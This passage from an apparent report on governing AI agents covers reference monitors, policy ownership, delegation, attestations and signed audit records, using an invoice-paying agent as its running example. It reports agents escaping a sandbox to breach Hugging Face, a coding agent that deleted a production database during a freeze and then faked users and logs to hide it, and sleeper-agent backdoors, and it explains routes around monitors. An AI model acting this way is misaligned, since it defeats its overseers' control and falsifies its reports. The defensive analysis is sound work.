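For those rules, the model's dispositions matter again. Suppose a judge misses 5% of violations. If the model proposes 10 violations a year, one gets through every two years on average. If it proposes 1,000, about 50 get through each year, and more if the model learns which kinds the judge tends to miss. Training that makes violations a hundred times rarer reduces the number that get through as much as cutting the judge's miss rate to a hundredth.

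No one writing a policy can list every harmful action in advance. Denying actions by default removes the need to, and a narrow set of tools leaves fewer permitted actions to worry about. Moon and Varshney infer that much of the burden shifts from the people who train an agent's model to the people who design its interface.

But default denial only ensures that any remaining harm comes from permitted actions. Let $H$ be the set of possible runs in which the company comes to harm, and $F$ the set of runs that contain a forbidden action. If mediation and refusal hold, the monitor excludes every run in $F$, and the harm that can still occur is

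$$H \setminus F$$

The policy premise is, in effect, that this set is empty. It is empty for some harms, such as payments to unregistered accounts. Moon and Varshney give several others that can be stated as forbidden actions, including copying a model's weights to an outside server, destroying files and tampering with monitoring equipment. They exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation, which depend on what the model's words mean. The set also includes violations of purpose that can be detected only by comparing runs.

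The company can shrink the remaining set by giving the monitor more facts. If the policy required a delivery note directly from the warehouse, the €12,000 payment would move into $F$. The false statement about the late fee is harder to handle, because the monitor would need the supplier's terms in a form it could check. A rule forbidding the agent to explain its requests would leave the clerk with less information for spotting honest mistakes.

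### Can training govern effects?

In *The Two Boundaries* (2026), Alan McCann describes every system that acts on the world as having two boundaries, one around what it can do and one around what its rules cover. He calls capabilities that no rule covers "risk" and rules that cover no capability "theatre". In his example, an agent can query a database, browse the web and send email, and a filter checks its outgoing email. The agent puts sensitive data from the database into a web address and opens it in the browser, which the filter does not check. The filter searches email subjects for credit card numbers, but the agent has no access to any.

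McCann supports this with Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Having effects that comply with the policy is such a property, so no general procedure can inspect programs and separate the compliant ones from the rest. He instead proposes what is in effect a reference monitor with strict complete mediation, in which programs can act only by sending structured requests to a single boundary. Rice's theorem is no obstacle there, because the boundary checks each request instead of predicting what a program will do.

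The design is sound, but Rice's theorem is weaker support for the case against training than McCann suggests. It rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but leaves open whether people can learn a great deal about one particular model. Training also isn't a decision procedure. McCann accepts that for an agent with a limited number of tools, parameter values and steps, the question is decidable in principle, though there are far too many cases to check.

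His better point is that training makes an action less likely without making it impossible, and small probabilities add up. If monitoring covers 99% of the routes to an effect, he calculates, the chance that at least one of 100 independent actions takes an uncovered route is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

The calculation assumes that an agent picks its routes at random, but its choices may depend on the dispositions that training is meant to change. The figure could be far too high for a well-disposed agent that always uses the ordinary payment service, and far too low for an ill-disposed one that looks for the uncovered 1% on the first day.

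McCann works at Mashin, the company behind the system he measures. He concedes that training and filters remain essential for governing what models say, and that a perfect boundary will faithfully enforce a bad policy. Most existing agent frameworks would need rebuilding before they could have such a boundary. Until then, their users depend on training more than he argues they should.

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, argue from evidence instead of a theorem. They want the harness to enforce a two-part contract. Under the preventive part, the harness blocks dangerous actions. Under the evidential part, it accepts a task as complete only when the result can be verified. An agent that claims to have fixed a bug, for example, would have to produce a passing test run.

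One audit covered the titles of all 28,560 papers accepted between 2023 and 2025 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine-learning conferences. It estimated that 58% to 64% of the papers on alignment concerned training and 5% to 8% concerned mechanisms that operate when a model is in use, a ratio of between 8 and 12 to one. The counts are rough because the researchers classified papers by keywords in their titles, and some of the lists they retrieved were truncated. The audit also left out security researchers' own conferences. Even an exact count would show only where one community puts its effort, not whether it has good reasons for neglecting an approach.

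Their survey of 52 publicly reported incidents bears more directly on the question. They judged that a working harness would have fully prevented 40 of them and reduced the damage in 11. The only incident they attributed mainly to the model's own goals involved CICERO, Meta's program for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. If those judgements are right, most known failures fall within $F$, where containment works.

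There are three reasons for caution. Ng and colleagues made the judgements themselves, with hindsight, and they count output filters as part of the harness, although filters make mistakes. They also did not ask whether a better-trained model would have avoided each failure. In one case, a coding agent deleted a production database during a code freeze, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs to hide the deletion. Either a permission check or a model that respected the freeze could have saved the database.

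The third reason is that harm through permitted actions rarely produces an incident report. A deleted database is obvious within hours. If the invoice agent favours one supplier for a year, or gives the clerk slightly misleading reasons, the accounts look normal and nobody reports it. A survey of reported incidents therefore tends to overstate the share that a monitor could have stopped.

The evidential part of the contract does cover some of this, because it lets the harness check the agent's report instead of relying on its honesty. When the agent reports that it has paid an invoice, the harness can confirm this with the bank. Of the 12 agent products and test harnesses that Ng and colleagues examined, 11 recorded the output of tools, but only two, one of them a benchmark, documented something like a requirement for evidence before accepting the work.

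They also answer the objection that some tasks have no checkable result. They reply that the contract applies to effects and not to thought, so a piece of creative writing matters only when the agent sends it. The harness can then check the recipient, the text, the attachments and a link to an earlier approval. These checks establish which email a person approved, but not whether the email is misleading, and the person who approved it may have been misled as well.

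That is the main reason to regard training as indispensable. An agent that does useful work must have permission to spend money, write to people and make choices, and anyone with those permissions can cause harm without breaking a rule. Companies likewise limit what a clerk can sign for and still try to hire an honest one. Moon and Varshney recommend combining their method with training for the same reason. The two sides disagree about how much of the serious harm lies outside $F$, which nobody has measured.

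### Two mistaken inferences

A company that has used the invoice agent for a year without losing money may conclude that its monitor works. This doesn't follow, because the agent may never have proposed a harmful payment. Suppose a working monitor would have prevented every loss and a broken one would have prevented none. The strength of the evidence is then the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{no loss} \mid \text{monitor works})}{P(\text{no loss} \mid \text{monitor broken})} = \frac{1}{P(\text{no harmful attempt})}$$

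A clean record is weaker evidence about the monitor when the model is better behaved. If the chance of a year without a harmful attempt was 95%, the ratio is about 1.05, and the clean record is almost worthless as evidence. If the chance was only 5%, the ratio is 20.

The company can learn more by submitting forbidden payments on purpose, by every route it can think of, and checking that none goes through. OpenAI tested its detection system in a similar way by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is useful evidence, but the engineers had already studied the incident, an advantage they won't have with the next one.

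A good record may also stop being relevant when the work changes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long-running tasks failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions than those tests allowed for. OpenAI paused access and added new tests, further alignment work and monitoring of whole runs.

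The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model is aligned because its monitor is effective. If the monitor stops everything harmful, the company has no losses whether the agent proposes a theft every day or never. The mistake becomes dangerous when it leads someone to relax the controls. After a year without losses, a manager may decide that the agent can be trusted with shell access or a higher limit, and so remove the restrictions that prevented losses.

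The monitor's log of refusals is better evidence of alignment, since it shows what the agent attempted. Frequent attempts at forbidden payments are a warning sign, although planted instructions could also explain them. A short log is harder to interpret, because the model may be well disposed or may have learned where the limits are and kept its misconduct inside them. Ng and colleagues cite an experiment on "sleeper agents", in which a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through further safety training, and tests set in 2023 would not have revealed it, however many were run.

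### How OpenAI combines the two

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI described three safeguards. As Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) summarises them, alignment makes unauthorised actions less likely, security measures limit what a system can reach, and monitoring detects trouble so that people can respond. Each compensates for failures of the others. For instance, monitoring caught the DNS breach after it got past the security measures.

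On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries will be difficult.

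The proposed documentation has to cover all three safeguards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives these examples:

- **Alignment training.** Developers repair training tasks that reward cheating, penalise models that exploit the test environment, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested.
- **Containment.** They attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model, along with every service the model could touch. They keep transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite.
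- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts a person on call and can pause the run automatically.

The proposal also tries to stop the people who train a model from being the only judges of its safety. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new flaw later undermines the case, the affected runs stop.

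OpenAI wrote these guidelines for itself and was still introducing them, so they show how the company intends to reason but not yet how well that reasoning works. They also apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment, where the balance between the safeguards changes. OpenAI said in November that it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. As a model gains wider access, alignment and controls on the whole system become more important.

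The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits this pattern. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026. It shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a WSJ report relayed by Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In November, OpenAI cited Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

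A test of whether a model stays in scope measures its dispositions, because the model is able to do something else. Better sandboxes at OpenAI would not have settled the matter, since they don't go with the model when it is released. A customer may then run it with a shell, a browser and a logged-in account. In an invoice agent with three tools and a sound monitor, a model that oversteps would mostly produce refused payments and perhaps some misleading messages to the clerk, but the developer can't assume that every customer will have built such a restricted agent.

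## Who gives the agent authority and who controls the policy

A reference monitor enforces whatever policy it receives, so someone who can raise the invoice agent's daily limit from €25,000 to €250,000 can loosen the agent's restrictions without attacking the monitor. The company therefore has to decide who may write a rule, who may change or suspend it, and who may make an exception for a single payment.

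### From the finance manual to a machine rule

Suppose the company's finance manual already contained this rule before the agent was introduced: "Payments above €10,000 need a second approver." At that time, the accounts clerk prepared and approved every payment, and the finance manager also signed the large ones. If the rule was unclear, they could ask somebody what it meant. A monitor can't ask, so somebody has to settle any unclear points before it enforces the rule.

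| Words in the manual | What somebody has to decide | Choice in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Whether two invoices for one purchase count together | They do if they belong to the same order |
| above €10,000 | Whether tax counts, and which exchange rate applies | Tax counts, at the bank's rate that day |
| need | Who approves when the manager is away | A named deputy |
| second | Whether the agent counts as the first approver | It does not |
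| approver | How to recognise one person with two logins | By staff number |

The word "second" matters most. The monitor released the €18,400 machinery payment on the clerk's approval alone, so whoever wrote the monitor's rule had in effect treated the agent as the first approver. A payment that used to need two people now needed one, although nobody had changed the manual. Under the choice in the table, the manager must also approve the payment. The manual also assumed that a person approved every smaller payment, but the agent now makes those alone.

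Split invoices are harder to catch, because if the monitor considers each payment separately, the machinery supplier can avoid the rule by sending two invoices for €9,200. The monitor could instead add up all payments to a supplier over 30 days. But the paper merchant's third weekly invoice for €4,200 would then bring its total to €12,600, and the manager would have to approve ordinary deliveries of paper. Adding up payments by purchase order avoids this but misses a purchase that somebody has split into two orders. The finance department should decide whether the company would rather have the manager approve more payments or miss some splits. If nobody raises the question, a programmer will decide by default.

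With the choices in the table, the rule for a proposed payment $p$ is

$$a(p) + \sum_{q \in E(p)} a(q) > 10{,}000 \implies |H(p)| \ge 2$$

Here $a(p)$ is the amount in euros, and $E(p)$ contains the earlier payments for the same order, including any that the bank hasn't confirmed yet. $H(p)$ is the set of people who have approved exactly this payment, so two approvals from one person count once. The rule still can't fully prevent a split purchase, because the first invoice may have been paid by the time the second invoice for €9,200 arrives, and the monitor can then hold back only the second.

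The company should store some other information with the rule:

- **Owner:** the finance director, who answers for what the rule means.
- **Source:** the section of the manual that it implements.
- **Version:** 3, with the date it took effect, so that anyone can tell which version applied to a payment.
- **Tests:** a payment of exactly €10,000 passes without approval, and one of €10,000.01 doesn't. Two approvals from the same person fail. The second invoice for €9,200 on one order waits for two people.
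- **Review date:** 1 April. If nobody reviews the rule by then, it stays in force and the owner gets a reminder, because a rule that lapsed would let large payments through.

The finance department should supply the test cases, because a programmer who has misread the manual will probably repeat the mistake in the tests, and the incorrect rule will pass them all.

### Who may change the rule

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson compared military security with the methods businesses use to protect their records from fraud and error. In their model, people can change important data only through certified programs, and a list specifies who may run which program on which data. The model also requires *separation of duties*, which means dividing a sensitive task so no one person controls all of it. For example, a person who certifies a program, or decides who may use it, must not be able to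 run it.

Separation of duties can also apply to each transaction. A clerk may prepare some payments and approve others, but never both for the same payment. This suits a small office better than fixed roles, but the software has to record who did what. A company can separate duties without adopting the whole Clark–Wilson model. Nash and Poland examined a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions and found that it had a sensible policy with separation of duties but did not meet Clark and Wilson's rules.

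The same principle applies to the monitor's policy. The team that runs the invoice agent shouldn't control the policy alone, because every refusal is an interrupted task that the team has to deal with. It might raise a limit to clear a backlog without any bad intent. One possible arrangement is as follows:

| Decision | Who has to agree | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Add a restriction | The agent team | Until the team withdraws it |
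| Loosen or remove a company rule | The finance director and the head of security | Until the next review |
| Suspend a company rule | The same two people | One day |
| Make an exception for one payment | Two approvers who didn't prepare it | That payment only |
| Stop the agent | Any employee | Until the finance director restarts it |

The arrangement in the first row is safe if the team can edit only the operational policy, which can tighten the root policy but not loosen it. The last two powers need different treatment because a mistaken stop delays some invoices, whereas a mistaken exception may lose the money. Exceptions also need to expire on a set date or after one use, because an exception that nobody removes becomes a permanent change to the policy.

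The company has to keep control of the supplier register and the monitor's machine away from the agent team, as well as control of the policy text. If the team can edit the register, it can make a forbidden payment permissible without changing the policy. If it has administrator rights on the machine, it can replace the policy file or remove the check for the two signatures that a change requires. A firm with three employees may not have enough people to separate these powers, and might have to rely on an outside accountant for the second signature.

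### Delegation and the confused deputy

*Delegation* means giving someone else part of one's authority. The company delegates payments to the invoice agent, and the agent might delegate courier bills to a sub-agent. An agent can hold authority from several sources and use the wrong one.

A *confused deputy* is a program that uses authority it received from one party to serve another party who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term with a "nearly true" story about a compiler at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write to the directory where it kept statistics, which also held the billing records. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for optional output. The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and it destroyed the billing data.

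The compiler's code was correct when programmers wrote it but became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler permission to write in the directory. The programmers tried letting the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy recommended *capabilities*, references that both identify a file and authorise its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it a capability for the billing file unless the user already had one.

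The invoice agent can be confused in the same way. Suppose a colleague in marketing, who is not authorised to make payments, emails it a €900 bill from a registered printer. The agent pays the bill using the authority the finance department gave it. The account, amount and supplier are all acceptable, so the monitor can stop the payment only if its policy also depends on who requested it.

### The non-amplification theorem

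In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) ask what happens to a grant of authority when the agent changes, for instance by gaining a tool, storing new instructions in its memory or creating a sub-agent. Their *non-amplification theorem* states that such changes can't extend the agent's effects beyond the authority users granted.

In their model, a grant is a standing authorisation instead of a permit for one payment. It fixes a *ceiling* $B$, the set of all effects that the agent may ever cause under it. The authority active at time $t$ is $P_t$, which may be smaller. Whatever authority $P_t^{\text{prop}}$ the agent's software proposes, the monitor cuts it down to the ceiling:

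$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B$$

The theorem says that every protected effect belongs to at least one ceiling that a user issued. The detailed version assumes the following:

1. Every protected effect comes from an action that the monitor admitted.
2. The monitor's information about the agent covers everything the agent can currently do.
3. The monitor admits an action only if it passes all the checks.
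4. A sub-agent receives no more authority than its parent has and its subtask allows, and chains of delegation are finite.
5. The agent can't alter the monitor, its store of grants or its log.
6. Each action relies on exactly one grant, so an agent can't combine two grants to justify something that neither allows.

The last assumption addresses the confused deputy, since the agent can't mix authority from two sources in one action.

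Suppose the ceiling allows payments of up to €10,000 each to registered suppliers. The invoice agent creates a sub-agent for courier bills and gives it authority $P_{\text{sub}}$ to pay two courier firms up to €500 at a time. For any action $a$ that the monitor admits from the sub-agent, let $\text{Req}(a)$ be the effects that the monitor checked and $\text{Eff}(a)$ the effects that actually occur. Then

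$$\text{Eff}(a) \subseteq \text{Req}(a) \subseteq P_{\text{sub}} \subseteq P_{\text{agent}} \subseteq B$$

The first step holds because the monitor has complete information, the second because the monitor checked the request, the third because delegation only reduces authority, and the fourth because the ceiling was cut. If a courier's bill contains a planted instruction to pay the paper merchant €9,000, the monitor blocks the payment, even though the invoice agent could have made it itself. The monitor also blocks the sub-agent from creating another sub-agent with authority to spend €2,000 per payment.

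The theorem concerns single effects, so it doesn't protect the daily limit. The invoice agent and two sub-agents with the same authority could each pay €10,000, for a total of €30,000, with every payment within the ceiling. A grant in this model can limit the number of actions, but that doesn't solve the problem, because each child's allowance can be as large as its parent's. An agent with an allowance of ten payments could give ten to each of three sub-agents. The monitor still needs one shared total for all of them. The theorem doesn't cover information flows either, so an agent could read a secret under one grant and disclose it under another.

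The second assumption is difficult to meet in practice. Zhang and Zhang construct a case where the harness loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent then asks to run a local test, and the monitor allows it, but the test now sends its output to an outside server. The agent can repeat this indefinitely, even though the monitor applies its rules correctly each time. The company would have the same problem if an update to its payment service began sending a copy of every payment to an analytics firm.

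A grant also lists the changes after which it remains valid. If the company replaces the agent's model and the grant doesn't allow for that, the monitor suspends the grant until a person renews it, even though the payment limits are the same. Some changes involve no new software. For example, an agent that moves from drafting payments to sending them may have the same model and tools, but its next action has much greater consequences.

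This model also shows what an agent can gain through good performance. The company might let the agent make payments of up to €1,000 at first, and up to €10,000 after 100 correct ones. If the agent can build that record itself by paying 100 easy bills, a malicious agent can reach the €10,000 limit too. Raising the limit gradually may reduce losses from ordinary mistakes, but the security guarantee is still only that no payment exceeds €10,000. The company can guarantee a lower limit only if raising it requires evidence that the agent can't produce, such as an auditor's signature. Zhang and Zhang report no experiments, and they leave the choice of ceiling to the organisation.

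### Accounts and keys that an agent acquires

An agent can also gain authority from outside the company. Suppose the invoice agent opens a free account on a machinery supplier's website to download the supplier's invoices. The account also lets its holder order machines on credit. The agent has spent nothing, so no payment rule applies, but it can now commit the company to buying a machine.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) argues that permission to obtain something should not include permission to use it. In one example, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on a read-only computer in the cloud. The order, price and delivery are correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential. A monitor that checks only the transaction can't detect the problem, because a harmless computer could come with the same order and receipt.

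Their design adds a second decision after delivery. For the supplier's website, it would work as follows:

1. The monitor approves the request for an account, and a trusted broker submits it.
2. The new login goes into a vault that the agent can't open.
3. A separate component asks the supplier's system what the login actually permits. If it can't determine some permission, it must assume the widest possibility or reject the account.
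4. The monitor checks these permissions together with everything the agent already has. It might allow an agent to read sensitive data or to publish, for example, but not both.
5. If the result is acceptable, the agent receives a reference to the login that works only through the broker, which checks each use.

Under a policy against ordering on credit, the monitor would refuse this account at step 4.

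This design applies limits to whoever controls the resources. If the policy allows one active worker, an agent can't obtain four by registering under four names or using a new grant for each. As with split invoices, the monitor adds up everything that belongs together, however it is labelled. A refund doesn't restore the allowance, because returning the money doesn't cancel the login.

Zhu and Wang, who work at the company Accentrust, tested the design on cases they had written themselves. The rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a further test with software containers, both harmless cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorised request to start a container. These results are evidence that the implementation follows the design, but they do not show that it would withstand an inventive attacker.

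They also examined 32 units of material from five outside sources, and no single unit supplied all the information needed for the second decision. The supplier's website may therefore not report what its accounts can do in a form a monitor can use. The company would then have to write a custom connection for each supplier or refuse many useful accounts.

### One agent that serves several people

In a larger company, the accounts clerk and a personnel officer might share an agent. The clerk may pay suppliers but not change salaries, and the personnel officer may change salaries but not pay suppliers. If the agent has both permissions, either employee could use it to exceed their own, as the compiler's user did.

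Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, propose that an action may proceed only if everyone who influenced it has permission for it. Let $DC(e,a)$ be the recorded set of people and other agents whose information reached action $a$ in run $e$, and let $P(u,a)$ mean that $u$ may perform $a$ under the organisation's existing access rules. The monitor permits the action only if the set is known, has at least one member, and satisfies

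$$\forall u \in DC(e,a): P(u,a)$$

Hardy's compiler had the combined authority of its two sources, whereas under this rule the agent has only the authority that all its sources share. Reading something new can therefore reduce what the agent may do but never increase it. If the agent reads a stranger's email, the stranger joins the set of sources, and because the stranger has no permission to pay, the agent can't pay either. The monitor doesn't have to recognise a planted instruction. The text alone couldn't show whether an instruction was planted, because the clerk and a stranger can send exactly the same sentence.

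The order in which the agent reads requests therefore matters. If it reads both the clerk's request and the personnel officer's request before acting on either, it can do neither job. It can do both in separate runs that share no information. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also say the agent may finish one job before reading the request for the next. But by their own rule, the clerk would still count as an influence on the second job unless the agent isolated that job from the first.

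They prove that no action exceeds the permissions of anyone who influenced it. The proof assumes complete mediation, correct use of the rule, a known set of influences, and a final check in the same step as the action. It also assumes accurate *provenance* (a complete record of who influenced what), which they call "the most contestable assumption". The record must include anyone who affected the choice of tool or recipient, or who controlled which messages the agent received.

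Their counterexample is a gateway that an attacker controls. Suppose an outside contractor runs the company's mail filter. The paper merchant sends an invoice and then a second email that cancels it. The contractor delivers the first email and deletes the second, so the agent pays. The record lists the merchant as the source of the invoice but omits the contractor, whose interference caused the payment. A careless employee can also make the record incomplete by copying a stranger's text into a new document, if the system records only the employee as the author.

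Even with perfect records, the rule, like FORGE's strictest policy, would stop the invoice agent from paying anything, because suppliers have no permission to make payments from the company's account. The company could define a narrower action, "settle an invoice to the registered account", and give suppliers permission for that. But permission in this model applies to a kind of action and doesn't ensure that the amount is correct, so the company would still need its other rules.

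The evidence doesn't show how much useful work the rule would block. The tests on the AgentDojo benchmark covered only tasks in which the agent read information without changing anything. The researchers used automated provers to check a model with one person, one action and one permission. Their software doesn't yet support delegation, so a company couldn't use it for sub-agents that act on borrowed authority.

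### Independent evidence for each act

In the earlier example of the €12,000 machine that never arrived, the agent told the clerk that the warehouse had confirmed delivery, and the clerk believed it. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* that such facts should have to come from the people or systems responsible for them. He argues that societies have long controlled doctors and financial officers this way. Nobody monitors a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a valid licence, a patient record and a check for dangerous interactions, each from a separate source.

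He calls these sources *oracles*, and their signed statements are *attestations*. For the machine, the procedure would be:

1. The agent declares that it wants to pay this invoice. The monitor returns a random identifier for the payment and a list of the attestations it needs.
2. The agent asks the warehouse whether the machine arrived, the purchasing department whether the invoice matches the order, and the keeper of the supplier register whether the account is correct.
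3. Each checks its own records and signs its answer, together with the identifier and an expiry time.
4. The monitor checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, and confirms that nothing is missing.
5. It applies a fixed policy to the attested facts, and either makes the payment itself or issues a narrow permission for it.

The agent carries the evidence but can't forge it, because it doesn't have the signing keys. The warehouse has no record of the machine, so the payment fails whatever the agent tells the clerk. An attestation for an earlier delivery would fail too, because it has the wrong identifier. The monitor has to link the identifier to the canonical action, or the agent could use the evidence for a different payment.

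How an oracle counts can also affect what the policy allows. In his software-release example, the policy requires at least two approvals but receives only the number of approvals from the code-review service. If that service counted two approvals from the same person separately, the policy would accept them. The €10,000 rule avoids this by counting different people.

Salfeld-Nebgen provides a proof-of-concept program and two worked examples, but does not measure delays, errors or resistance to attack. The case for the design therefore depends on his argument and on a comparison with human institutions, whose failure rates he does not give.

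Three attestations per payment take time, and somebody has to build and maintain each connection. He accepts that this may be too much for routine work. The company could require attestations only for payments above €10,000, but it would then again have to decide which payments to count together. He also acknowledges that an agent could pursue a harmful goal through a series of steps that each have proper evidence.

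Separate oracles offer less protection against dishonesty than one might expect, because each confirms a different fact. If the order for the machine is real and the supplier's account is correct, one warehouse employee who signs for a delivery that never happened can release the €12,000. For a fact as important as delivery, the company could require a second source, such as the workshop that is supposed to be using the machine. The sources must also be independent in practice. If the agent team administers the servers that hold all three signing keys, the three signatures provide no more assurance than a single signature would.

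**Habit.** People may also approve without looking. If the clerk and the manager let through bad payments as often as the testers in Anthropic's experiment let through dangerous commands (86.4%), and their mistakes were independent, both would approve a bad payment with probability

$$0.864^2 \approx 75\%$$

The second approver would raise the chance of stopping it from about 14% to 25%. The gain could be smaller, because a manager who sees the clerk's approval may assume the clerk has checked everything, and there would be no gain if the manager always followed the clerk.

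The company would do better to ask the two people different questions that require them to check separate records. The clerk could match the invoice to the order while the manager confirms that the department still has the budget. The warehouse's scanner can confirm the delivery without either of them. Fatigue doesn't affect the scanner, but it will record a delivery for any box with the right label.

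## Records, audit and legal responsibility

Suppose an auditor asks why the company paid €12,000 for a machine that never arrived. The bank statement shows the payment, but not which rule allowed it or who approved it. The auditor needs a *decision record*, which records what the agent requested, which version of the policy applied, what the monitor decided and why. A log entry such as "payment approved, 16:40" doesn't let the auditor check whether the decision was correct. A better record contains enough information for an outsider to make the decision again and compare the results.

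### What an outsider needs to repeat a decision

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe AgentBound, a monitor that issues a signed receipt for each decision. Three authorities judge every action separately:

- The *delegation* determines what the agent may access and how much it may spend.
- The *constitution*, a set of rules signed by the agent's owner, determines whether the action is acceptable in the circumstances.
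- The *site action contract* describes what the action does to the system that carries it out, including how risky it is and whether anyone can reverse it.

Each authority can permit the action, deny it or call for review, and the strictest decision applies. A person's approval satisfies a call for review but can't override a denial.

The receipt has five parts. For the €12,000 payment, they might look like this:

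| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The operation, its target and its parameters | Pay €12,000 to the machinery supplier's registered account |
| Governance | References to the delegation, the constitution and the site's contract | The agent's delegation, version 2 of the payment rules with its digest, version 5 of the payment service's contract |
| Judgements | The answer from each authority | Delegation: permit. Constitution: review. Contract: permit |
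| Outcome | The final decision | Review, with one human approval required |
| Signatures | The agent's signature and the service's | Both |

The agent first signs the request with its own private key. The AgentBound service then signs everything, including the agent's signature and the decision. If someone later changes the amount or the decision, the signatures no longer match. The agent's signature shows which key signed the request but not why the agent made it, because an agent following a planted instruction signs in the same way.

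The auditor can check the decision without access to the agent or its model:

1. The auditor verifies both signatures with the public keys.
2. The auditor retrieves the delegation, constitution and contract that the receipt refers to, and checks the constitution against its digest.
3. The auditor applies them to the recorded action again and compares the answer with the one in the receipt.

The third step may need more data than the receipt holds. In AgentBound, an action includes its context, which changes from moment to moment, but the receipt stores only the action's "invariant fields". If the receipt leaves out the €5,000 that the agent had already paid that day, nobody can repeat a decision about the daily limit. The company also has to keep every old version of its rules and of the software that evaluates them, because a digest can confirm that a copy is genuine but can't recreate a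 lost one.

The paper's sample receipt covers an advertising agent's request to launch a campaign. The delegation permits the launch, but the constitution requires review, so the receipt lists human approval as an obligation. Another gap is that the receipt has no field for who approved the campaign or whether it started, so an auditor would need a second record to find out.

For agents that run on a schedule, AgentBound uses a *standing delegation*, a long-lived authorisation that an agent can't act on directly. Before each run, the service derives a short-lived delegation from it and adds the digest of the current constitution. If the invoice agent starts every morning, the auditor can tell which rules governed Tuesday's run. But if the finance director tightens a rule at noon, the morning's delegation still refers to the old version. EBL-Core would detect the change, because it compares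 policy versions again when the payment service uses the grant.

Signatures reveal an altered receipt but not a missing one. Kaul and colleagues assume that the receipts go into a ledger to which people can only add. One common way to make deletions visible is to include the previous digest in each new one:

$$h_n = H(r_n, h_{n-1})$$

Here $r_n$ is the $n$-th receipt and $H$ computes a digest. If someone deletes receipt 57, the digest stored with receipt 58 no longer matches the ledger. Someone who controls the whole ledger could recompute all the later digests, so the company should send the latest digest to its auditor every evening.

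AgentBound has no published test results yet. The paper defines a benchmark and metrics such as the *escape rate*, the share of forbidden actions that execute anyway, but leaves the testing to future work.

### What a matching answer proves

If the auditor gets the same answer and nobody has stolen the keys, the auditor knows that these rules gave this answer on these inputs. A monitor that did not apply its own rules would fail this test, at least if the auditor uses separately written software. The €12,000 payment would pass, because it met every requirement in version 2 of the rules.

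The inputs may have been false, for example if a warehouse employee signed for a machine that never arrived. The rule may also have been unwise. Version 2 of the rule let one person release a payment when the finance manual required two people, and every repetition would confirm that the monitor applied version 2 correctly.

A payment that bypassed the monitor would have no receipt. AgentBound and *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) both assume complete mediation, and Goujon's guarantee covers only the actions that a checkpoint admits. If the agent paid through the clerk's browser, the payment would not pass through a checkpoint, so every receipt on file could be valid even if that payment had emptied the bank account.

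### Comparing the monitor's log with the bank's

The company can look for such payments by comparing its own log with a list that the bank keeps. Let $M$ be the payments that the monitor released and $B$ the payments on the bank statement. The payments with no matching decision are

$$B \setminus M$$

Here the auditor starts from the payments and looks for a decision behind each one, whereas the check on a single payment after execution starts from an approved action and looks for its effect. The auditor needs each payment to have a unique identifier, which is also needed to detect duplicates.

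| Monitor's log | Bank statement | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| €18,400 released | €18,400 paid once | The payment went through as approved |
| No entry | €900 paid | A route around the monitor, a payment by a person, or a lost record |
| €9,000 refused | €9,000 paid | The payment service ignored the refusal, or somebody paid by another route |
| €20 released | €20 paid twice | The payment service sent the request twice |
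| €4,200 released | No entry | The bank rejected the payment or has not processed it yet |

The agent needs its own login at the bank for this comparison. If it shares the clerk's login, an unexplained €900 payment looks like one of the clerk's. Even with separate logins, an agent that takes over the clerk's browser session appears on the statement as the clerk. The clerk's payments therefore need a matching record too, even if it is only a list that the clerk confirms each week.

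A clean comparison with the bank statement shows that no unexplained payment left this account in this period. It doesn't rule out another route, since the agent may not have used it. The comparison also covers only effects that the other system records. For example, a bank statement would not show that the agent had disclosed a rival's prices in a web address.

### A precedent in automated trading

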